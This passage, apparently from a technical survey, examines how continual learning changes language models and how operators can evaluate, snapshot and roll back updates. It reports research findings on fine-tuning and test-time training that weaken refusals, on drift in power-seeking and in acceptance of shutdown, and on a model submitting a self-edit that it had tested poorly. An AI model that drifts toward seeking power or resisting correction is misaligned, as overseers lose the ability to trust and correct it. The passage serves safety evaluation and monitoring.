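Written notes could reduce this further. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post, describes a model that writes memories and documentation for its later sessions. These would supply the right information, but any real gain in intelligence would come only with the next generation of models. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, a set of notes on an article, reports another argument against updating weights: training involves careful data selection, oversight and evaluation, and developers can't repeat all of this whenever an agent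 learns something.

Patel objects to relying on context mainly because the cache keeps growing. In Llama 3 70B, each token adds 320 kilobytes, so 40 million tokens would take 12.8 terabytes for a single worker. A 75% reduction like Kimi Linear's would still leave 3.2 terabytes. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise, and that developers waste their most valuable data by discarding what models learn in use. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) adds that models can underuse evidence from far back in a long context.

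Patel concedes that weight updates need far more examples than learning in context does. Successful products have therefore learned a single task from all their users' data. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions people accept. A single user's sessions rarely provide enough data for this kind of training, which encourages developers to share updates across all users, the widest and riskiest scope.

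Mirtaheri and colleagues compared storing memory in context with storing it in weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a stream of 109 tasks in four environments, such as one code repository or one database, and scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping transcripts of earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding an adapter trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. With transcripts alone, the agent looked things up less often but also frequently skipped checks that the current task needed. Training the adapter helped restore those checks.

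Context works less well when the tasks have little in common. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then finance questions, then biology. One method that rewrites the prompt improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks was one that updates the weights while keeping the model's behaviour close to the previous version's. In-place TTT showed no steady improvement, as one would expect of a method that resets after every input.

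For an assistant that keeps doing similar work, lasting weight updates currently seem to add little beyond what saved text provides. They may matter more as the work becomes more varied. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a forum post, argues that practical continual learning methods could be closer than most people think, and that they would affect alignment research that assumes frozen weights.

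Longer contexts wouldn't remove the safety problem, though, because a context that an operator keeps for six months is also accumulated state. If a user talks the assistant into something in the first week, that exchange is still in the context six months later, even though no weights have changed.

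## Measuring how updates change behaviour

An assistant that has accumulated six months of state may behave differently from the version its developer tested. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to compare its answers with those of a stated reference version, which requires a record of what the assistant had processed before each answer.

### Which updates came before the answer

Studies of models that update in use often report only how many updates a model made, or how often. Suppose two copies of our assistant each make two updates during a conversation, and the second update stores the date correction. If one copy writes a date just before its second update and the other just after, they will write different dates despite making the same number of updates.

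*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) proposes an evaluation framework called the Control Map. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator decides which updates could affect an answer. The software then logs, in order, the updates that were complete when the model gave each answer. Finally, the evaluator checks whether two ways of updating led to different behaviour.

The log has to include the order because a count can hide it. In the earlier delta-rule example, (0, 3) replaced (2, 0). With the two writes swapped, (2, 0) would have replaced (0, 3), whereas an additive memory returns (2, 3) either way. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of updates of each kind always determines the final state only if every pair of updates gives the same result in both orders. (Where the order matters, updates are also harder to undo.)

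Layers such as Gated DeltaNet update their memory at every token, so a full log of the updates would be enormous. But the starting state and the input determine those updates, apart from rounding, so it should be enough to record both, along with the model version and its update settings.

The Meta team tested how much it matters which layers update most often, using a model of about 760 million parameters with a Titans-style memory. They divided its 24 layers into four groups of six. One group updated its memory after every chunk of 16 tokens, and the other three updated after every second, fourth and eighth chunk respectively. These rates can be assigned to the groups in 24 ways, all with the same nominal number of updates. On 6,000 needle-in-a-haystack questions, accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2% depending on the assignment. Frequent updates seemed to help in the earliest and latest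 layers and to hurt in the middle. The best assignment may well be different for other models and tasks, but the test shows that two systems with equal update counts can perform very differently.

Different update schedules can produce identical behaviour on short inputs. A group that updates after every fourth chunk and one that updates after every eighth behave the same until the input reaches 64 tokens. In SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, only one of 1,954 questions was that long. Swapping those two rates between groups could change accuracy by at most 1/1,954, or about 0.05 percentage points, and accuracy did not change in any of the six such comparisons. An evaluator who tested the schedules only on SocialIQA might wrongly conclude that these rates don't matter. The 0.05-point limit holds only if the log is complete, because an unlogged cache that affects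 the answers can make the scores differ by more.

### Learning a fact, keeping it and leaving other answers alone

The Control Map separates three tests of an update. Acquisition is whether the model uses the new information immediately, retention is whether it still does so after later updates, and locality is whether its unrelated behaviour stays the same. For the date correction, the evaluator would check that the assistant writes 04/03/2026 in its next reply, still does so after many other instructions, and hasn't started quoting American prices in pounds.

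Zhao and colleagues applied these tests to LoRA adapters trained on false facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to language models. They used six small models or checkpoints, and each adapter learned four facts in turn. The retention test required the target answer to be more likely after all four edits than before any of them, at least 20% of the edits to take effect, and at least half of those to last. The locality test allowed accuracy on neighbouring questions to fall by no more than five percentage points.

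All six passed acquisition, and none passed retention or locality. Four models failed retention because they learned facts and then lost practically all of them. One version of Pythia-410M learned 81% of the facts but kept fewer than 1% of those after the later edits. The two GPT-2 models, which answered only after the last edit, failed retention because too few edits had taken effect (8% and 5%), even though the target answers had become more likely on average. Locality damage ranged from 31 to 53 points, so relaxing the five-point limit somewhat would not have changed the locality results.

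Two of three established editing methods passed all three tests. All three methods calculate targeted changes to a model's weights instead of training an adapter. MEMIT passed every test on a new set of 160 CounterFact facts, with locality damage of 2.1 points, and AlphaEdit did so in a separate experiment with eight edits. ROME passed acquisition and retention in all 13 configurations but never passed locality.

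Passing a test on one dataset doesn't reliably mean passing on another. On WikiRecent, another fact dataset, the same MEMIT configuration damaged unrelated answers by 43 points. MEMIT did 2.6 points less damage than ROME on CounterFact, but 7.5 and 15.9 points more on two other datasets. The datasets differed in both their facts and their test questions, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal. An operator would have to test an update method on the kind of material it will be used on.

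### When activations move and answers don't

An evaluator who can read the model's activations can also measure how far an update moves them, without scoring any answers. But a large movement does not necessarily make the answers worse.

*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) adds a memory to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that updates during inference and persists. The model uses the last two or three tokens to look up rows in a built-in table, then adds the result to its activations at the second layer. Wu leaves this table fixed and stores all changes in a separate patch. As text arrives, a small trained network selects what to write, and a version of the delta rule combines it with what the patch already holds. These updates take no gradient steps, and clearing the patch restores the original model.

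Wu wrote 35,000 word-inflection exercises in seven languages into one patch without clearing it, then tested the model on 128 unrelated mathematics questions. The model's activations had moved by 41.8% of their original size just before the output layer and by 188% at the second layer. Yet the loss on the correct answers fell from 0.904 to 0.846, so these answers had become slightly more likely. On programming questions, the activations moved by 23.8% and the loss hardly changed.

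The cause was a colon followed by a new line, which appeared after "Input" in every inflection exercise and after "Solution" at the end of every mathematics question. In both cases the model looks up the same eight rows, and the patches on these rows had grown to between four and ten times the size of the original rows. When Wu set these eight patches to zero, the movement at the second layer fell from 188% to 2.9%, the movement before the output layer fell to 18.8%, and the loss rose back to 0.902. The eight patches had therefore caused most of the movement and nearly all of the improvement.

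Wu still considers the movement a defect and proposes limiting how large each patch can grow. This seems right for safety, because the improvement is on one set of mathematics questions, while those eight rows affect any prompt with a colon at the end of a line, including prompts nobody tested.

The experiment also shows why acquisition and retention need separate scores. Writing the exercises into the patch lowered the number of correct answers by 12 out of 448, so the memory had learned very little that it could forget. After each language's exercises were written, accuracy on that language changed by an average of only 0.26 points over the rest of the run, which would look like excellent retention if it were the only score.

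### Alignment drift under fine-tuning

The behaviours that matter most for safety include refusing dangerous requests, telling the truth and accepting correction. An unintended change in these behaviours is called alignment drift. The most detailed measurements come from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on chosen examples.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 aspects of alignment in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training on mathematics or programming. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which software checks the model's own solutions and rewards correct ones. Supervised training shifted the alignment scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning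 by 1.53. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted under supervised training and three under reinforcement learning.

Under supervised training, 28 of the 60 scores improved and 30 got worse, so a single overall score could have stayed almost the same while individual behaviours changed by up to 26 points. Safety and controllability (which includes accepting shutdown and not seeking power) were among the areas that changed most.

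Elcock and colleagues then penalised the model during supervised training for departing from the original model's output probabilities. On two of the models, the strongest penalty they tried reduced the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty discourages any change from the original model's behaviour, good or bad, so it also reversed some improvements. The reinforcement learning runs were also anchored to the original model, which may partly explain why they drifted less.

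Behaviour can also recover without the model returning to its earlier state. During supervised training, some measures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence), got worse early on and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from the original throughout. Across aspects of alignment, though, larger internal shifts tended to accompany larger changes in behaviour, with correlations as high as 0.95.

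The choice of training examples also matters, even when all of them are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers by gradient size, which indicates how strongly each example would change the model. They trained models on 3,000 of these examples, chosen for having the largest gradients, for having gradients near the median, or at random. Their alignment score measures how well a model's refusals survive random changes to its weights.

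| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: score retained | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: score retained | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 62.2% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 15.1% |
| Random | 72.6% | 12.7% | 78.0% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 83.4% | 5.8% | 87.6% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were often tasks with very short answers, such as classification. A chat model would normally write a few sentences, so a one-word answer produces a large gradient even though its content is harmless. Capping the size of each gradient did not solve the problem. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the middle group.

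This result doesn't show that surprising text would weaken refusals in Titans. Titans does use a large gradient as a sign that something is worth remembering, but it's the gradient of its memory's own error, not of the model's answer.

### Checking the instrument on an unchanged model

A shift of one or two points, like the average under reinforcement learning, could be due to chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an unchanged model can score differently when an evaluator asks the same questions again.

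*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a calibrated test for changes in a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. Three sets of questions test whether the model seeks more resources or autonomy than its task needs, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six different wordings. A separate language model classifies the answers.

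The most basic check is the null test, in which each model answers every question twice and the two sets of answers are compared as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so the measured difference must also be zero, within its margin of error. Across 40 versions of the models, the gap between the two samples on self-interest averaged 0.6 percentage points because gaps in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but a single gap was typically around 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. A three-point change measured from a single run of these questions could therefore easily be noise.

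Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions on self-interest, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer and up to 11 points for one that varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. On harmful requests, with 35 questions, the instrument could miss a drift of 11 to 23 points. A finding of no change therefore means little unless the smallest detectable drift is reported with it. Most of the noise came from the models, so a better classifier would barely reduce it.

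To see how the instrument responds to real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

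| Harmful share | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed drift that grew steadily with the harmful share. Kaplan also measured the model's activations along directions associated with particular traits, and these had moved steadily too. The internal measurement therefore detected a real change that the default behavioural test had missed. In Delta N-gram, by contrast, a large internal change came with no loss in the answers tested. Internal and behavioural tests measure different things, so an evaluator needs both, with reasoning on and off.

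Kaplan also put 100 exchanges of bad medical advice in Qwen's context. With reasoning on, Qwen showed little or no drift, although the test could have detected a shift of about 2.5 points on self-interest. Fine-tuning used 60 times as many examples, so this is not a fair comparison of context with weights.

### From fine-tuned models to models that update in use

Of the experiments above, only those on the 24 update schedules and Delta N-gram used a memory that the model writes to during inference. Neither measured refusals, honesty or acceptance of correction. The CounterFact results come from adapters and edits applied to ordinary models, and the results on alignment drift come from fine-tuning.

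The closest link between the two groups comes from gradient steps that an ordinary model takes just before it answers. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that briefly training a model on a harmful request before it answers can make some smaller models less likely to refuse, even though the software resets the weights after each answer. Larger models stayed close to their original behaviour.

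The fine-tuning figures do not apply directly to fast-weight models. Fine-tuning changes the slow weights, which hold the results of safety training. A TTT or Gated DeltaNet layer does not change these weights as it runs, which could make drift smaller, but it makes thousands of updates on unselected text, which could make drift larger. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for these models. They are more relevant to dynamic evaluation, test-time reinforcement learning and TTT-E2E, which take gradient steps on a model's ordinary layers, although TTT-E2E also trains the network beforehand to prepare it for those steps.

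The measurement methods carry over to fast-weight models more easily than the numbers do. An evaluator could have a model read a long document, then compare its answers to Kaplan's questions with the answers it gives in its starting state. Both versions would need the same text in their attention windows, to separate the effect of the memory from that of the recent text. The evaluator would also need to run the null test on the memory after the document, because the model could be more variable in that state than at the start.

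A question is also input, so asking it can change the memory. Zhao and colleagues switched off writing to memory before they scored the answers in their experiments on update schedules, and queries did not alter Wu's patch either. This prevents the questions from changing the memory being tested, but an assistant in use keeps writing to memory while it answers. An evaluator should therefore ask each question from a fresh copy of the same state, and also run some longer conversations with writing left on.

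## Snapshots, comparisons and rollback

An evaluator who asks each question from a fresh copy of a memory needs a saved copy to start from. A snapshot is a saved copy of all the writable state, and a rollback is a return to it. With a snapshot from before an update, an operator can also treat the update as a proposal and reject it if the results are bad:

1. The software stops writing and saves a snapshot.
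2. It makes the update on a copy and stores the change in a separate file.
3. An evaluator compares the old and new versions on acquisition, retention and locality.
4. The operator accepts the update or deletes the file.
5. After accepting it, the operator keeps the snapshot and a log of later inputs, in case a problem appears later.

Nobody can review a Gated DeltaNet layer's writes one at a time, so a session is a more practical unit to review. The assistant uses its changed memory during the conversation, and the operator decides afterwards whether later sessions may start from that memory. A rollback restores only the system's own state, so it can't take back an invoice that the assistant has already sent to a client with the wrong date.

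### What a snapshot must contain

The Control Map framework from Zhao and colleagues counts the update method's state as part of the mutable state, alongside the model's. This matters in Titans because, with momentum, restoring only the memory delays a write instead of undoing it. In the earlier example, a memory returned (2, 0) for a key, and writing (0, 3) moved the output halfway, to (1, 1.5). Suppose the operator restores the memory M but leaves the momentum's running total S as it was. Over the next two tokens, S adds back half of the original change and then a quarter of it, even if those tokens contain nothing relevant to this key. The output becomes (1.5, 0.75), then (1.25, 1.125), and gradually returns to (1, 1.5).

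The table shows what happens if the operator restores everything else but misses one piece.

| Missing piece | Result after the rollback |
|---|---|
| Fast weights | The lesson still affects answers, although the words that taught it are gone |
| Momentum | Earlier gradients write part of the lesson back |
| Adapter | The trained change stays in use |
| Optimiser's running totals | The next training step still leans towards the rejected examples |
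| Attention cache | The model can still look up the rejected text |
| Text waiting for the end of a chunk | The model writes the lesson when the chunk ends |
| Saved notes | The software puts the lesson into the next session's context |

The software should save all parts of a snapshot at the same moment, because they depend on one another. For example, an updated model computes different keys and values from the same text. If the operator restores the old weights but keeps the new cache, the model will use keys and values that the old weights would not have produced. The snapshot should also identify the slow weights and the update settings, since a fast-weight matrix normally works only with the model that produced it.

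### Storage

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers. Adapters for 128 such matrices have 16.8 million numbers in total, which take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing one version of these adapters for each of one million users would take about 34 terabytes, and storing 30 daily versions would take about 1,000 terabytes.

Resuming training from a snapshot later requires more storage, because the optimiser's state must be saved too. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running totals for every trained number. At four bytes each, these add 134 megabytes per user, four times the size of the adapter. Full snapshots for one million users take about 168 terabytes. An operator can avoid storing the totals by clearing the optimiser at the end of every session.

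Large fast-weight memories take much more storage. If fast weights make up 40% of a model with 3 billion parameters, as they can in LaCT, one copy takes 2.4 gigabytes. Saving one version for each of a million users would take 2,400 terabytes.

### Removing an update from the middle

Undoing the latest update is simple, because the operator can load the snapshot from just before it. It is harder to remove an update when others have followed. Suppose an empty delta-rule memory receives two full-strength writes under the key (1, 0):

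- Update A writes (2, 0). The memory returned nothing before, so A changes the output by (2, 0).
- Update B writes (0, 3). The memory now returns (2, 0), so B changes the output by (−2, 3), and the key returns (0, 3).

The operator then finds that A was a mistake and subtracts its change. The key now returns (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3), a value that nobody wrote. A memory that had received only B would return (0, 3). The results differ because B's change included a −2 to cancel A, and this −2 remains after the subtraction.

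Subtraction would work in a purely additive memory, because B would have added (0, 3) regardless of what the memory already held. If the memory also had a forgetting gate, the operator would need to subtract only the part of A that had not yet faded.

Gradient training has the same problem. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for two batches at the starting weights θ₀, and let H_B be the matrix that describes how g_B changes as the weights move. After a step on A, the gradient for B is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the two steps lead to

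θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Adding ηg_A back cancels A's own step but leaves the last term, which is A's effect on B's step. With η = 0.001, this term is tiny for one pair of updates. But every later update can contain such a term, and after 1,000 updates the total could be as large as A's own change.

### How long the order of updates leaves a trace

Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives a different last term, η²H_A g_B. The two results therefore differ by about

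θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, computed this difference for pairs of text types, such as code and news, and used it to tell which of two trained models had seen which order. This worked for 66 of 72 pairs (92%) across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When only one of the two trained models was available, the method beat chance on only one of the four language models. An auditor who has a single updated model therefore can't rely on this method to reconstruct the order of updates.

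Sweeney also measured how quickly the trace fades. In 20 runs with Qwen3-4B, both copies took 16 more training steps on the same batches of a third type of text. In the 18 runs where the trace initially pointed in the predicted direction, a median of 27% remained after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The trace didn't fade smoothly in some runs, and in some it reversed direction.

Both copies had trained on the same two types of text, so the measurement covers only the effect of the order. What the models learned from each type could last much longer than 16 more steps.

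The effect of order also depends on the optimiser. These experiments mainly used plain gradient descent. Sweeney cites an earlier result that with AdamW, a common version of Adam, the effect is proportional to η instead of η². At η = 0.001, that could make it about a thousand times as large, which is another reason to include the optimiser's running totals in a snapshot.

### Replaying the later updates

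Replay is a more reliable way to remove an update. The software loads the last snapshot from before the bad update, then repeats the other updates made since that snapshot in their original order. In the example, B would write to an empty memory, and the key would correctly return (0, 3).

Replaying the same events can reproduce a model's final state exactly. Zhao and colleagues compared 1,600 pairs of runs with the same model, update method, update strength, starting state and complete order of events, and both runs in every pair ended in the same state.

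The amount of work in a rollback depends mainly on how soon the operator notices the problem. Suppose session 3,450 was harmful, and the operator finds out after session 10,000. With a snapshot every 1,000 sessions, the software starts from session 3,000 and replays 6,999 sessions, leaving out session 3,450. Taking a snapshot every 100 sessions uses ten times the storage but reduces the work by less than 6%, because the software starts from session 3,400 and still replays 6,599 sessions.

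At RPMem's speed of 0.043 seconds per update, either replay would take about five minutes. If each session instead needed a minute of adapter training, a replay would take nearly five days. A memory shared by many users is the worst case, because removing one person's update means replaying everyone else's. The operator can skip the replay and load the old snapshot, but then the assistant loses everything it has learned since.

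Replay also requires the text of the later sessions, which some users may want deleted. And it can't recreate the conversations that would have taken place without the bad update. If the update made the assistant give a wrong date and the user spent three messages correcting it, those messages are still in the log. Replaying them would teach the assistant to correct a mistake it no longer makes.

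### In-Cell Learning

In-Cell Learning, which Liu and colleagues developed for models released in 4-bit form, makes it possible to recover the released version by rounding the updated weights. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a block of weights. All values within a certain interval, which Liu and colleagues call the weight's cell, round to the same code. The method changes each weight only within its cell, so the weight still rounds to its original code.

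Suppose a weight's code stands for 0.50, and the neighbouring codes stand for 0.40 and 0.62. Values between 0.45 and 0.56 then round to 0.50. The nearer boundary is 0.05 away, so the method lets the weight move by at most 0.05 in either direction, minus a small safety margin:

w = 0.50 + 0.05 tanh(z)

Training adjusts z through a pair of low-rank matrices like those in a LoRA adapter. The value of tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1. If tanh(z) is 0.6, the model runs with a weight of 0.53, and rounding 0.53 gives back the original code.

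For a 27-billion-parameter model, the released codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the separate update file takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. After an update, the software rounds every weight the method may change and checks its code against the release. In the largest test, all 24.35 billion of these weights matched. In each of two long sequences on a smaller model, one of 1.4 billion weights had left its cell, the range of values that round to the same code, by the sixth update. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 37,443 weights failed the check because 16-bit storage was too coarse for the smallest cells. Liu and colleagues fixed this by freezing about 272,000 weights.

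An ordinary adapter stored in a separate file lets an operator get the released model back, just as cells do, because it leaves that model untouched. But cells also limit how far each weight can move. In all 16 usable comparisons, forcing an adapter's changes into the cells reduced the damage to predictions on unrelated text.

Like forgetting gates, though, these limits don't bound the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues forced the result of a failed training run into the cells, every weight was within its limits, but the model's perplexity was 2.1 million. Their formula for predicting behavioural drift from the size of the cells underestimated the drift by a factor of 16 to 383.

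#### Capacity and forgetting

The cells can hold a useful amount of information. On published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. In a test with 1,000 invented facts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters recalled 66.7% of them, and its perplexity on unrelated text rose from 28.7 to 42.3. Unrestricted training of the same weights gave 59.3% recall and a perplexity of 74.8, but the comparison is inexact because the two methods mixed different amounts of ordinary text into the training.

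Each update uses up some of the room for later ones. In four sequences of tasks with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each task left 78% to 85% of the room that was available before it. From this, Liu and colleagues estimate that a file can absorb 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as it did in the first task, though one published model did not follow the pattern. Updates also erase some of what the model learned earlier. After five further updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned in the first task, or 84.8% if each update included samples from earlier tasks.

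When the room runs low, the operator can restore it by rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file, a step called consolidation. This changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes and lowered average accuracy on four standard tests by 0.80 ± 0.24 points. After consolidation, rounding recovers the new file instead of the original release, so an operator who may want the original back has to keep a copy.

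Liu and colleagues combined these steps in an 8-billion-parameter model, writing six tasks in sequence and consolidating after every second one. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of its initial recall on every earlier task. But it became worse at learning, and in one run its recall of a newly taught task fell from 76.1% for the first task to 37.6% for the last. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points over a full cycle, mostly because of the updates rather than consolidation.

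Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the release's validation doesn't cover the updated model, so the operator still has to test the updated model. All these results come from the group's technical report, and some are based on only one or two runs. In their experiments, the researchers also expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits to run the model, so the updated version doesn't yet keep the memory savings of the 4-bit file.

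### Testing an edit before accepting it

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a model that proposes changes to itself. Qwen3.5-27B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, received its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could read and replace weights by writing Python code, but could not compute gradients or use an optimiser. To test its edits, it could run itself up to 20 times per session. Its most visible fault was that it often ran out of tokens, sometimes after repeating one sentence hundreds of times.

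The old and new versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the software calculates dᵢ, the new version's share of correct answers minus the old version's. The estimated gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

SE = s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of problems. Because each problem serves as its own control, differences in difficulty between problems don't obscure the effect of the edit.

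In the stricter of two procedures, the software also tests the finished edit once on problems the model can't access during the session. The model receives the result and then submits or withdraws the edit. Over the first eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. On 490 new problems, the best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, The Rio Times' report on the study (2026), gives the third gain as 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

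The best edit raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. This bias helps set the forgetting gate, so the model had probably made its own fast weights fade sooner. An update to slow weights can therefore change how a model remembers in every later session, even if its fast weights reset each time.

An acceptance test needs plenty of questions that the old version answers correctly. In the less strict procedure, which had no reserved test, one of the smaller models, with 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss.

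Fan and colleagues also tried a repair without a snapshot. They took a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which lowered the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which brought the copy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Loading a snapshot of the original weights would have restored full accuracy.

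The study measured accuracy and whether answers finished, so it doesn't show whether the accepted edits changed refusals or honesty. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model before anyone uses it. The newspaper found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026, but an automated newsroom produced the article, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

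### Reading the difference between two versions

Behavioural tests can miss a change that nobody thought to ask about. An evaluator with two snapshots can also examine the difference between their weights, D, by splitting it into simple parts in order of size:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the change has a strength σ and two directions, called singular vectors. The input direction v triggers that part, and u is the direction in which it moves the output. Update B in the earlier example has only one part. Its v is the key (1, 0), its u points along (−2, 3), and its σ is √13, or about 3.6.

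Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the directions in which a fine-tuned model's weights differ most from its base model's correspond to newly acquired behaviours. Software can monitor when the model's activations line up with these directions. In models trained to forget a topic, this monitoring detected use of the topic with up to 95.42% accuracy. The method also revealed what the fine-tuning of released models, including Llama and Qwen, had focused on, such as mathematics, emoji or prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

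Looking at the largest parts makes sense for a broad change, but a rare behaviour might produce only a small part. Zhong and Raghunathan report high precision, meaning that most of the behaviours they flagged were real, but precision doesn't measure how many they missed.

The model can also describe the difference in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on artificial weight changes with known descriptions. With the adapter added, a compatible fine-tuned model described how fine-tuning had changed it. They demonstrated this in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned knowledge. A description is easier to read than a list of singular vectors, but the model generates it and could omit or invent a change.

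A plausible result also needs a control. Sweeney translated weight differences into lists of the 20 most affected tokens. Lists made from random changes of the same size contained 35% to 49% of the same tokens, so some tokens seem to respond to almost any change. An evaluator who saw only the real lists could overinterpret those tokens.

These methods address changes from training. Fast weights would need their own tests because thousands of unrelated writes may overlap in one matrix. For now, reading the weights seems most useful for suggesting questions to ask the model. It does not provide enough evidence to accept an update without behavioural tests.

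### The EU rule on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as biometrics, or in certain regulated products, and they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. According to paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system that has passed needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as one if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

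Under the Act's preamble, the initial assessment must also have covered those changes (European Commission, *Recital 128*). The Commission's text of Article 43 doesn't yet include the July 2026 amendments, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced only paragraph 3 of that article, so the rule on continued learning still stands.

The exception covers predetermined changes to both the system and "its performance". A provider would therefore probably have to describe how the system's behaviour may change, as well as how the update method works. In-Cell Learning's limits on each weight would be useful to document, but a provider could make a stronger case by also specifying the tests each update must pass and the conditions for rolling an update back.

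Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. A provider that finds a harmful update through monitoring can return to an earlier version only if it has kept a complete snapshot.

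## Where to draw the line between transient and persistent change

A provider that has to document how its system may change after release first needs to decide which changes count. For safety, it makes more sense to start from how long a change can keep influencing outputs (its persistence horizon) than from whether it changes the weights. A model with Gated DeltaNet layers rewrites some of its weights at every token and may lose all those changes a minute later, while a chatbot with frozen weights can keep a note about a user for years. If only weight changes counted, the provider would have to keep retesting the first system and could ignore the second.

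### Horizon and storage place

Niu and colleagues define the persistence horizon as how long a system keeps the state changed by an update, which may be parameters, prompts, fast weights, added modules or external memory. They distinguish it from the supervision horizon, the range of evidence behind each update. Either horizon can be long while the other is short, so a method can learn from one observation and keep the result for months. The persistence horizon can also depend on the operator instead of the method. For example, Tent, a well-known method for adapting image classifiers, updates after every batch of images, and the operator can run it with or without resets.

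Niu and colleagues leave out ordinary caches, but once these are included, storage place and horizon give four combinations.

| | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Context or text | An ordinary cache, which the server drops after the conversation | Saved text notes, which the software loads into later sessions |
| Weights | Fast weights that reset after a document | An adapter that the operator keeps |

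Suppose a user persuades the assistant on Monday to leave out its safety warnings. If the change is in a cache, or in fast weights that reset, the warnings return on Tuesday because the new session starts from the state that the evaluators tested. If the change is in a saved note or a retained adapter, the warnings may still be missing. In both cases, it makes no difference whether the change is stored in the weights or outside them. That distinction is also a poor guide to behaviour within a session, since context can have the same effect on an output as a change in weights.

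Other researchers draw the line in a similar place. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which introduces a series of forum posts, calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to the model's weights, context window, memory banks, tools or surrounding software. By this definition, the CLAUDE.md files in which coding agents keep notes on a project are an early form of continual learning. Zhao and colleagues also treat weights, adapters and memory modules as persistent state.

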